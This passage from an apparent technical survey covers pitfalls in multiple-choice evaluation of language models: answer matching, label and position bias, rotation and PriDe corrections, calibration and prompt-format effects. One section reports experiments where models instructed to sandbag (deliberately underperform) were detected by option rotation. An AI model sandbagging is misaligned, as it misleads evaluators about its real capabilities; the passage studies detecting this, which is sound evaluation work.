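A model that isn't shown the answer options can't use them to work out the answer. Its replies are harder to grade, though, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model answers the question without options and a second model compares the reply with a reference answer. The second model only has to check whether the reply means the same as the reference, not whether it is true.

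They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems for which software can reliably check free-form answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with the software on individual problems, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the reply without a reference answer | 0.72 |
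| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching to a reference | 0.98 |

A tiny model that had the reference answer graded answers better than a model nearly 400 times its size that didn't. Of the errors made by multiple choice, 85 percent were problems that Qwen got right with options and wrong without them. On MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA-Diamond, people also graded the free answers. Recent models that compared free answers with the reference agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Grading by matching also changed the ranking of several models.

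The value of 0.26 shows that choosing the right option poorly predicts writing the right answer to a mathematics problem. Multiple choice could still measure something else, because this comparison uses free generation as the standard. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a model can often check a proposed solution more easily than it can find one. The gap may be smaller for recalled facts.

Answer matching is limited as a test of hidden knowledge because removing the options and the instruction to reply with a letter brings back the refusals that the evaluator was trying to avoid. Each question also needs to have one specific answer when the options are removed, so evaluators have to reword some questions, as Epifantsev and colleagues did with WMDP.

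### Four checks on a letter score

None of these checks is expensive, and each finds errors that the others can miss.

| Check | What to compare | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Option mass | The total probability of the labels, on refused and answered questions | Too low: the model was about to write something else |
| Text sample | The letter score and the written answer to the same prompt | Too low: the model would have chosen another option |
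| Options-only run | Accuracy with and without the question | Too high: the options give answers away |
| Open-ended version | Accuracy with options and with answer matching | Too high: the model recognises answers that it can't produce |

A low option mass would probably have exposed the problem with Gemma, whose first token was usually not a label. It might not have exposed Llama-2-70b-Chat's preference for C after the dummy example, because a model can put high probability on the labels overall and still give the most to the wrong one. Detecting that kind of error requires a sample of text replies. With 200 randomly chosen replies, an observed disagreement of 10 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell Model P from Model Q. Adding a step-by-step version of the same 200 prompts would also show how much worse the model does when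 it answers immediately.

The options-only score needs a correction for position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on the judges' questions without seeing them, but most of its margin over the 25 percent expected by chance came from choosing A 92 percent of the time, when A was correct for 29 percent of the questions. Ovcharov calculated the score expected from position preference alone by multiplying the share of the model's choices in each position by the share of correct answers there, then adding the four products. For Llama, this gave 28.7 percent, half a point below its actual score. Testing each question with the correct answer in each of the four positions removes the need for this correction but takes four times as many runs.

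In the open-ended version, evaluators need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly by letter, but when asked to write its answers, it gets 40 right and refuses 30. Refusals could explain all of the 30-point gap or none of it. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the two scores on the 70 questions the model did not refuse. If it got 42 of those right by letter, close to the 40 it got right in writing, most of the gap is due to refusals. If it got 60 right by letter, it probably got many of its answers from the options.

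## How the order and labels of the options change the result

Llama 3.1 8B's preference for A in the options-only test was extreme, but many models have a weaker preference of this kind even when they see the question. Their scores therefore depend partly on where the right answers are in the list.

Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose certain labels or positions regardless of the options' content. It can come from token bias or position bias. Token bias is a preference for a label itself, such as giving the token "A" a higher probability than "D". Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first or the last. An ordinary test can't separate the two because it always labels the first option A.

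Researchers usually score an open model by the probability it assigns to each option's label, but they record the letter that a closed model writes. A written letter can differ between runs when the model uses a higher temperature or reasons before answering, and an evaluator can mistake that variation for an effect of option order.

### Moving every right answer to one label

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models for selection bias on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. In one test, they moved every right answer in MMLU to the same label and included no solved examples in the prompts.

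| MMLU accuracy, percent | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B (scored) | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B (scored) | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B (scored) | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (generated) | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B scored 15 points higher when the right answer was always A and 12 points lower when it was always D. It scored 14 points lower than gpt-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order, but higher than gpt-3.5-turbo when the right answer was always A. Falcon was instead biased towards D.

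The models' choices also showed these preferences. On samples of 1,000 questions where each label was correct 250 times, llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent.

Models may favour some letters because those letters are more often the right answer in the training data. However, models of different sizes in the same family, trained on the same data, did not share a consistent pattern. Each model tended to favour similar labels across subjects. Solved examples in the prompt could reduce the bias, but they could also change which label the model favoured. For example, llama-30B avoided C when given no examples and favoured it when given five.

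To measure the bias, Zheng and colleagues could have counted how often a model chose each label. But a test with more right answers at C would make even an unbiased model choose C more often. They used recall instead:

recall(ℓ) = (questions with the right answer at ℓ that the model answers ℓ) / (questions with the right answer at ℓ).

RStd is the standard deviation of recall across the labels. It is zero when the model does equally well wherever the right answer is, so a model can have a low RStd at any level of accuracy. When the right answers were moved to each of the four labels in turn, Llama-30B's accuracies had a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Its RStd in the original order was 8.5. Using the second figure to measure the effect of the labels requires assuming that questions with the right answer at A are about as hard as those with it at D, since each question appears only once.

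### Separating the label from the place

Zheng and colleagues used two ablations, experiments that disrupt one element to see what depends on it. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. This stops a preference for the first position from favouring any particular letter, but leaves a preference for the letter A intact. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model answer with the text of an option, which leaves only position bias.

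The table shows the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, which generated all its answers, together with some simpler attempts to reduce the bias.

| Prompt | RStd on MMLU | MMLU accuracy | RStd on ARC | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Labels shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Labels removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Digits instead of letters | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
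| Instruction to consider the options without bias | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

Shuffling the labels barely changed RStd, but removing them nearly eliminated it. Removing the labels also reduced the bias of most open models. An exception was llama-2-70B, whose RStd on MMLU rose from 4.1 to 4.9 without labels, perhaps because its token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that token bias is the main cause of selection bias and that position bias varies irregularly between models and tasks.

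The evidence from removing labels is weaker for the open models than for gpt-3.5-turbo. Removing the labels leaves no label probabilities to compare, so Zheng and colleagues scored the open models on the text of each option instead, normalising for length. Part of the fall in RStd may come from this change in scoring. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, but it makes the prompt unnatural, and gpt-3.5-turbo lost three to four points of accuracy in that test.

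#### Why removing the labels usually cost accuracy

When the prompt contained no solved examples, removing the option labels lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to comparing the options by their wording, and they advise against removing labels to reduce bias. Robinson and colleagues had already found that comparing wordings was less accurate than scoring letters on most tests.

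In their tests with five solved examples, average accuracy without labels rose by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points on the three benchmarks, and all 20 models improved on CommonsenseQA. Gpt-3.5-turbo, which wrote out its chosen option, lost at most half a point even without examples. The loss of accuracy without labels therefore seems to come mainly from scoring option wordings when the prompt has no examples to show what an answer should look like.

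#### Uncertainty between the leading options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, studied the same problem in generated answers from GPT-4 and InstructGPT. They used the answer key to find the option orders that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. The gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-4 to 74 points for InstructGPT, both on a test of logical deduction.

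These gaps are not comparable with the 27 points between llama-30B's best and worst labels, because the best order can differ from one question to the next. Guessing also produces a gap, even when a model has no preference for a label or position. Three options can be arranged in six orders. A model that guessed independently in each order would be right at least once on 91 percent of the questions and right all six times on about 0.1 percent, which gives a gap of about 91 points.

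Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters when a model is uncertain between its two or three leading options, and that position bias then decides between them. On more than 60 percent of the questions where reordering the options changed GPT-4's answer, it also changed InstructGPT's, which suggests that the questions themselves are partly responsible. One such question was what most items in shops are even when on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". Order generally had the strongest effect when the two leading options were first and last, and a weaker effect when they were next to each other.

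Zheng and colleagues object that this study never varied the labels independently of the order. Moving an option from first to last in a list of five also changes its label from A to E, so the results can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. They also point out that the study tested only two models, both closed. The criticism applies more to the name "position bias" than to the finding about uncertainty, which later work supports.

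### Averaging over rotations

An evaluator can cancel much of the bias by asking each question with its options in several orders, even without knowing the bias's source. Four options have 24 possible orders, and five have 120. Cyclic rotation needs only as many orders as there are options. For four options, the orders are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, so each option appears once under each label.

For each option, the evaluator takes the probability of whichever label the option has in each rotation, then averages:

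average(*o*) = (1/*n*) Σᵣ *P*(label of *o* in rotation *r* | *q*, *r*),

where *q* is the question and *n* the number of options. The option with the highest average is the answer. Every option gets the benefit of the favoured label once and the handicap of the disfavoured label once.

Averaging the probabilities lowered RStd on MMLU by an average of 8.7 points across the 20 models and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Correcting for unlucky placement does not fully explain the higher accuracy. Llama-30B, for example, rose from 53.1 to 57.2 percent, but the mean of its four accuracies with moved answers is only 53.4. Most of its gain therefore comes from combining several readings of the same question before choosing an answer, which Zheng and colleagues compare to consulting a group of expert models.

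To measure how well a model does with the options in a typical order, an evaluator should calculate accuracy separately for each rotation of the options and then average the accuracies. Averaging the probabilities across rotations before calculating accuracy shows how much knowledge the evaluator can extract from all the rotations together, and often gives a higher figure.

### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

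Rotation multiplies the cost of a test by the number of options. PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, reduces this cost by rotating only a small sample of questions to estimate the model's preference for each label. It rests on an independence assumption: what a model thinks of an option doesn't depend on the option's label or place, and its preference for a label doesn't depend on which option the label stands beside. The observed probability is then a product,

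*P*(ℓ | *q*, *r*) = prior(ℓ) × belief(option at ℓ in *r*) / *Z*ᵣ,

where the prior is the preference for the label, the belief is the model's view of the option's content, and *Z*ᵣ makes the probabilities in rotation *r* add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over all *n* rotations gives

mean log *P*(ℓ) = log prior(ℓ) + (1/*n*) Σᵢ log belief(*o*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σᵣ log *Z*ᵣ.

Each option appears at label ℓ exactly once, so the middle term is the same for every label. The last term is also the same for every label. The mean log-probabilities therefore differ between labels only because of the prior, and the evaluator can recover the prior by applying softmax to them, without knowing the right answers.

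PriDe averages the priors from the sample into one prior for the whole test. For each remaining question, it divides each label's probability by that prior and rescales the results so they add up to one. With a sample of 5 percent and four options, PriDe takes 1.15 times as many passes through the model as an ordinary test. For the 3,668 WMDP questions, that would be about 4,200 passes, compared with 14,672 for full rotation.

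PriDe rotates the options' contents but keeps A as the label of the first option, so the prior it estimates combines token bias and position bias. It removes them together and can't show how much each contributed.

#### A case with two options

Suppose a model has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer and 0.4 in the wrong one, and a prior of 0.7 for label A and 0.3 for label B. When the right answer is labeled A, the products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B. Dividing 0.42 by the sum of the products, 0.54, gives A a probability of 0.778. The same calculation for the other order gives the second row.

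| Place of the right answer | Probability of A | Probability of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.778 | 0.222 | A, right |
| B | 0.609 | 0.391 | A, wrong |

The model picks A in both orders, so a test with only one order would mark it right if the right answer were labeled A and wrong if it were labeled B. The right answer gets a probability of 0.778 as A and 0.391 as B. Averaging these gives (0.778 + 0.391)/2 = 0.585 for the right answer and 0.415 for the wrong one. The evaluator therefore records the right answer regardless of order, though the average is slightly below the model's belief of 0.6.

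To apply PriDe, the evaluator averages each label's log-probability across the two rows. The mean is −0.374 for A and −1.221 for B. Their exponentials are 0.688 and 0.295, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3, the original prior. Dividing the first row by this prior gives 0.778/0.7 = 1.111 and 0.222/0.3 = 0.741, and rescaling these recovers the belief of 0.6 in the right answer. The second row gives the same result.

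#### How well PriDe works

The recovery is exact here because the example satisfies the assumption and uses the question's own prior. A real question's prior may differ from the sample's. With a 5 percent sample, PriDe lowered llama-30B's RStd on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6, close to the 3.2 from full rotation. The model's accuracy rose only from 53.1 to 54.0 percent. For llama-2-70B, RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7, so the correction can make a mild bias worse.

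PriDe mostly changes answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer is usually the model's original second choice. It changed 11.8 percent of llama-30B's answers, while full rotation changed 24.6 percent.

A prior estimated in one subject also reduced bias in others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. For tests of hidden knowledge, the sample used to estimate the prior should include hazardous questions as well as harmless ones, because refusals or deliberate underperformance could change the label preferences on the hazardous questions.

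### How often answers change and where they go

RStd combines two behaviours that *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) separates. The paper scores the answer letters of 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks, with the options in every rotation. It counts a question as flipping if the model chooses different contents in different rotations. One example asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was at A. The question counts as flipping because the content at A changed, even though the chosen letter did not.

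The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. Positional skew is the standard deviation, across the labels, of the shares of answers that the flipping questions give to each label. A model that always chooses the same content for a question uses each label once over the full set of rotations, so only flipping questions can make the overall distribution of labels uneven. This leads to an exact relation:

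standard deviation of label shares over all questions = flip rate × positional skew.

In an invented example, one model flips on 60 percent of questions with a skew of 0.05, and another flips on 10 percent with a skew of 0.30, so both have an overall standard deviation of 0.03. The first is often uncertain but favors some labels only slightly, while the second is usually consistent but strongly favors certain labels when it flips. When each question appears with its right answer at every label, RStd is similarly the product of the flip rate and how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies with the label of the right answer.

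Flip rates were much lower in more accurate models (rank correlation −0.95). Part of this is arithmetic, since a model with few wrong answers has few questions on which it can flip. But the relation also held among four-option tests where accuracy was too low to limit flipping. Within a test, the questions that flipped usually had a smaller gap between their two most probable options. These measured probabilities support Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty.

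Positional skew was more closely related to label preference. Answers that changed when the options were reordered tended to go to the labels favoured by PriDe's estimate of the model's prior over labels, and dividing out that prior reduced the skew.

#### What the corrections change

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method from Wei and others (2024), in which the evaluator asks each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. The evaluator then multiplies the two probabilities for each option and chooses the option with the largest product. The table covers tests with at least three options. Placement range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy when all the right answers are moved to each label in turn.

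| Correction | Placement range, points | Change in accuracy, points | Change in questions always answered with the same wrong option, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Product with reversed order | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then the product | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the product had similar effects on the placement range but differed on other measures. PriDe lowered the skew by roughly a third and left the flip rate almost unchanged, while the product lowered the skew by roughly a quarter and removed about a third of the flips. Only the product reduced how often two models swapped ranks between rotations.

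If every question had exactly the prior that PriDe estimates, and the model's beliefs did not depend on the order of the options, dividing out the prior would make the model's answers agree across rotations. But PriDe hardly reduces flipping, and the answers mostly disagree, so at least one of these conditions does not hold. Ok and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is error in the estimate, preferences that differ between questions or something else.

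The product cannot remove every label preference. Reversing four options swaps the content at A and D and the content at B and C, so the product cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D but not a preference for A and D over B and C. When Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of both kinds to the models' logits, the product removed the first completely and left the second. PriDe largely removed both.

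Greater consistency is not evidence that a correction has uncovered more of what the model knows. The product made answers stable on more questions, but the share of questions with a stable wrong answer (last column of the table) grew by more than accuracy did. In about nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice.

### Identical labels and written answers

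Another way to remove token bias without access to probabilities is to give every option the same label. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a dash before each option and asked the model to write out the text of its answer. A small embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then found the option closest to the reply. They tested this protocol on 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only generated answers.

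One test measured how much a model could score without any knowledge. It had 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "right" answer, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. With ordinary letter labels and five solved examples, some models had median accuracies above 95 percent over the different answer placements, and every model's mean was at least 40 percent. With dashes instead of letters and with written-out answers, the medians fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points. Several models came close to chance, but a few remained around 50 percent.

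The scores above 95 percent reflect more than label preference, because Nowak and colleagues moved the right answers to one position in both the test questions and the solved examples. A model could therefore succeed by repeating the letter that answered every example. This pattern was mentioned explicitly in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The dummy example similarly drew Llama-2-70b-Chat towards C, so evaluators who use solved examples should vary the position of the right answers in them.

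On real benchmarks, the dashes cut the variance of accuracy across placements to about a third, with a small loss of average accuracy and about 3 percent more computation. On ARC, accuracy varied less for 11 of the 13 models. On every benchmark except the science test GPQA, the placement changed in the examples and test questions together, so most of this gain comes from protecting against patterns in the examples as well as preferences for certain labels and places.

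The protocol labels every option with the same dash and asks the model to write out its answer instead of giving a letter. This makes it less suited to questions that a model refuses, because the model might start refusing again if it has to write out a hazardous answer. Identical labels also don't remove position bias, because one option still comes first.

### Order effects in recent models

Stronger models are much less sensitive to option order on questions they can answer, but almost all the evidence comes from answer letters the models generate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once with the five options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Six were frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The other two were small models, with 7 and 8 billion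 parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Switching between the two orders changed whether frontier models answered correctly on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the questions, and whether the small models did on 25 to 30 percent. These figures leave out changes from one wrong option to another, so the share of answers that changed could be higher, especially for the small models. Every model's overall accuracy changed by less than one point.

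Ku attributes the small models' changes to random variation because about as many answers became right as became wrong. In another part of the study, the small models answered the same questions five times with the options in the same order. All five answers agreed on only 35 and 45 percent of the questions, compared with 89 to 95 percent for the frontier models. Much of the small models' apparent sensitivity to order would probably have appeared without any reordering.

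Ok and colleagues made that comparison directly for three recent OpenAI models, using 535 MMLU questions and one-letter replies. They asked each question with the options in four rotations and repeated the original order once.

| Generated answers that differ, percent | Same order asked twice | Original order and another rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2 | 6.7 |
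| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8 | 21.0 |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers significantly more often when the order of the options changed. Its answers changed on a fifth of the questions, which exceeded ordinary variation by about four percentage points. Without the repeated run, an evaluator could have attributed all of these changes to order. Ok and colleagues found no significant preference for any label in the three models, although their test was conservative.

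A model can answer exam questions reliably and still have a weak position preference, because its knowledge can override that preference. Questions without a right answer are a stricter test of position preference. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They generated five answers to each version of a scenario at temperature 1 and shuffled the options every time. If position had no influence, the models would choose each position equally often.

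In the crisis scenarios, which had five options, the models chose the option in each position between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected if position had no effect. In the arms-control scenarios, which had two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second 65.3 percent of the time. In scenarios about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the most uneven split between the first and second options was 50.2 to 49.8 percent, but almost every answer recommended against pursuing them.

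Jensen and colleagues do not regard the unevenness as a major concern. That seems fair for most of the results, since shuffling the options prevents a bias towards one position from systematically favouring one action. The unevenness is harder to dismiss in Llama's arms-control answers, 65.3 percent of which went to the second position. If some of those answers always went to the second position and the rest depended only on content, the first group would have to make up about 31 percent of the total. Llama also answered these questions inconsistently, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 49 percent of the prompts. Gemini did so for 86 percent and showed no significant bias towards either position.

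Order effects in recent models thus seem to occur mostly on questions to which the model has no firm answer. These include questions at the edge of its knowledge, which matter most when an evaluator is trying to decide whether a score slightly above chance is real. Evaluators of hidden capabilities also often test small open models, and good results from frontier models don't show that small models are robust to option order.

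### Rotation as a test for deliberate underperformance

An evaluator can also rotate the options to find out how a model produces a low score. If the model recognises right answers and avoids them, its choices should follow the content of the options to their new positions, while a model that just picks a convenient position should keep picking it.

*Below-Chance Blindness* had suggested a preference for certain answer positions, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested this. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions to underperform. Each model saw the questions in their original order and with the options rotated by a random number of positions. Cacioli recorded the letter each model generated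 at temperature 0.

Only Llama-3-8B clearly followed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent, still above the 10 percent expected by chance. Accuracy alone would have suggested a weaker model answering as well as it could, but the letters Llama-3-8B chose were much clearer evidence that it was following the instruction.

| Llama-3-8B told to underperform | E | F | G |
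|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers, original order, percent | 51.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Share of answers, rotated order, percent | 49.9 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy when the right answer is here, rotated order, percent | 72.1 | 33.3 | 34.0 |

When told to underperform, one of the three models chose each letter about as often after rotation moved every option as it had before. Its accuracy was only 4.3 percent when the right answer was at A. Under ordinary instructions, the same model spread its answers almost evenly across the letters, and rotation made no significant difference to its accuracy. The other two models still spread their answers evenly when told to underperform.

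The result is less clear for individual questions. Llama chose the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3 percent of the questions, below the 50 percent threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it followed position. It chose the same content in its new position on 19.7 percent and did neither on 43.0 percent. The evidence therefore supports a general tendency to choose E, F and G rather than a fixed rule of answering E. Since the labels stayed in alphabetical order, this tendency could come from the letters, the positions or both.

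Llama's answers also reflected some of the knowledge it was withholding, even though its overall accuracy had fallen by 16 points. About a tenth of the questions had their right answer at E after rotation. Llama chose E on 72.1 percent of these, which implies that it chose E on about 47 percent of the others. A model that ignored the content would have chosen E equally often in both groups.

A model that keeps choosing the same few letters may be sandbagging, or it may be unable to connect labels with options. The evaluator needs to compare the model's answers on hazardous and harmless questions in the same format. If the model spreads its answers evenly on harmless questions but favours a few letters on hazardous ones of similar difficulty, inability to use the format is an unlikely explanation. An even spread on hazardous questions doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model could recognise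 the right answers and replace them with varied wrong ones.

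## How the wording and layout of the prompt change the result

Rotation changes the order of the answer options but not the rest of the prompt, called the prompt template. The template consists of the instructions, labels, separators, worked examples, chat markers and final words before the answer. A model can score quite differently on two templates that mean the same thing to a person.

### The parts of a template

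Here is an invented question in two complete templates.

```
Question: Which organ produces insulin?
A. liver
B. pancreas
C. kidney
D. spleen
Answer:
```

```
Question:: Which organ produces insulin?
A) liver
B) pancreas
C) kidney
D) spleen
Answer::
```

The two templates differ by only six characters: two extra colons, and four brackets in place of full stops. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses changes this small, and changes in capitalization, to measure how much a template disturbs a model's processing of the question and options. Many templates have more parts than these two, and each part can affect the score.

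| Part | Typical variation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Reply with a single letter", or none | Makes the reply more likely to start with a label, an explanation or a refusal |
| Separators and spacing | One colon, two colons or a line break | Changes the tokens just before the answer |
| Label style | "A.", "(A)" or "1." | Changes which tokens the evaluator has to score |
| Worked examples | Their number, order and answers | Show the format, but draw the model towards the labels they contain |
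| Chat markers | Present or missing | Lead the model to answer a request or to continue a document |
| Final answer cue | "Answer:" or "The correct answer is:" | Makes a label more or less likely as the next token |

Even brackets around the answer labels may change the score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) cites a post by Armen Aghajanyan, who reported that an unreleased model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU with labels written "(A)" instead of "A".

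No single cue or set of markers suits every model. Bondielli and colleagues ended their prompts for base models with an unfinished sentence ("the correct answer is:") and those for instruction-tuned models with a question ("what is the correct answer?"). They also used each model's own chat format if it had one. This gives every model a natural prompt, but the templates may account for part of any difference between base and tuned models.

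### Why the same knowledge gives different scores

As a simplification, the logit of a label is the sum of two terms:

*z*(ℓ) = content(ℓ) + shift(ℓ, template).

The content term depends on the question and the option beside the label. The shift is the amount the template adds to the label's score, regardless of the question. If a template shifts all the labels equally, their ranking stays the same. In the insulin example, suppose the first template shifts no labels and the second raises A by 1.0.

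| Option | Content | Shift, second template | Probability, first template | Probability, second template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, liver | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | **0.47** |
| B, pancreas | 2.0 | 0 | **0.55** | 0.39 |
| C, kidney | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D, spleen | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The content terms are the same in both templates, but the recorded answer changes from pancreas to liver. If B had led A by more than 1.0, the model would have chosen B in both, so a shift mostly affects questions the model is unsure about.

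A prompt's format clearly affects a model's internal activations. Sclar and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B prompts in ten formats and recorded its final-layer activations just before it answered. A simple classifier identified the format from these activations with at least 98 percent accuracy on all 31 tasks. This doesn't prove that the effect is a fixed shift, which remains a simplification.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses how large the effect on the answer can be. If two templates produce activations in some layer that differ by Δ*h*, the change in the answer's log-probability is, to a first approximation, at most

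‖∇ₕ log *P*(answer)‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

The first factor measures how strongly the answer depends on a layer's activations. In some layers of the older Pythia and GPT-2 models, the activations suddenly became more alike, but the first factor rose at the same point, which kept the limit from falling very low.

### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to estimate and remove the shift. They found three causes of bias in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models favoured labels frequent in the worked examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text.

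Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt could make a model appear to succeed or fail at a task. When a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, reordering the same four examples moved its accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of the reviews negative.

For one prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability on almost every review. Raising the threshold for choosing "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have brought accuracy to 94 percent. The probabilities therefore separated positive reviews from negative ones well, but the ordinary scoring rule didn't show this.

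To estimate the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues keep the template and examples but replace the test item with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. In one case, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. The correction is

**q** = softmax(**Wp** + **b**), with **W** = diag(**p**cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0,

where **p** contains the labels' probabilities for the real item, rescaled to add up to one, and **p**cf contains the same for the content-free input. The matrix simply divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. Since softmax preserves the order, the chosen label is

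argmax *P*(ℓ | item) / *P*(ℓ | content-free input).

In the case above, a review now counts as positive only if "Positive" gets a probability above 0.618. In the insulin example, a content-free input would give A a probability of about 0.475 and the other labels 0.175 each. Dividing each label's original probability by its content-free probability gives 1.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so B (pancreas) again scores highest.

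Zhao and colleagues average over three inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. With four worked examples, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0 to 85.9 percent. The method also reduced but didn't eliminate the differences between prompt formats, and it slightly lowered accuracy in a few tests.

The choice of content-free input affects accuracy after calibration. On the film reviews with one worked example, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 percent with "the" as the input and 79.4 percent with "the man." Some inputs meant to be content-free still carry content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) examines a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model tends towards yes, apparently because the two texts match.

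Lettered questions raise a similar difficulty, because an evaluator would have to replace the question and all four options with "N/A". Zhao and colleagues tested their method on classification, fact retrieval and information extraction, but not on lettered questions. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, also divides by an estimated preference, but it estimates that preference from real questions, so it seems the safer choice for letter scoring.

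Calibration is least reliable on questions where the model has hidden knowledge. An "N/A" placeholder contains nothing for the model to refuse, so the shift measured with it may differ from the shift on hazardous questions. The method also rescales the probabilities of the answer options, which hides refusals.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Harness, while Meta had adapted the code of the benchmark's creators. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, with five worked examples in each prompt.

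| | Original code | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the topic | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| What counts as the answer | The most probable of the four letters | The most probable token of all | The most probable string of letter plus option text |
| LLaMA-65B, percent | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
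| Falcon-40B, percent | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, percent | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B in the Harness but about 7 to 8 points lower in the other two programs. GPT-NeoX was near chance when scored on the answer letter alone, but 8 points above chance when the Harness also scored the wording of the options.

The scoring rule probably caused most of the gap, although people often cite this episode as evidence that prompt wording matters. The original code and HELM also used different prompts, yet their scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models. The Harness's developers later changed its MMLU test to match the original results.

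The original code and HELM may agree less closely on models that refuse to answer. After five worked examples, a base model's most probable next token is usually an answer letter, so the two scoring rules usually give the same result. If a chat model refused, HELM's rule would count the refusal as a wrong answer, while the original rule would ignore it and score the most probable letter.

### FormatSpread

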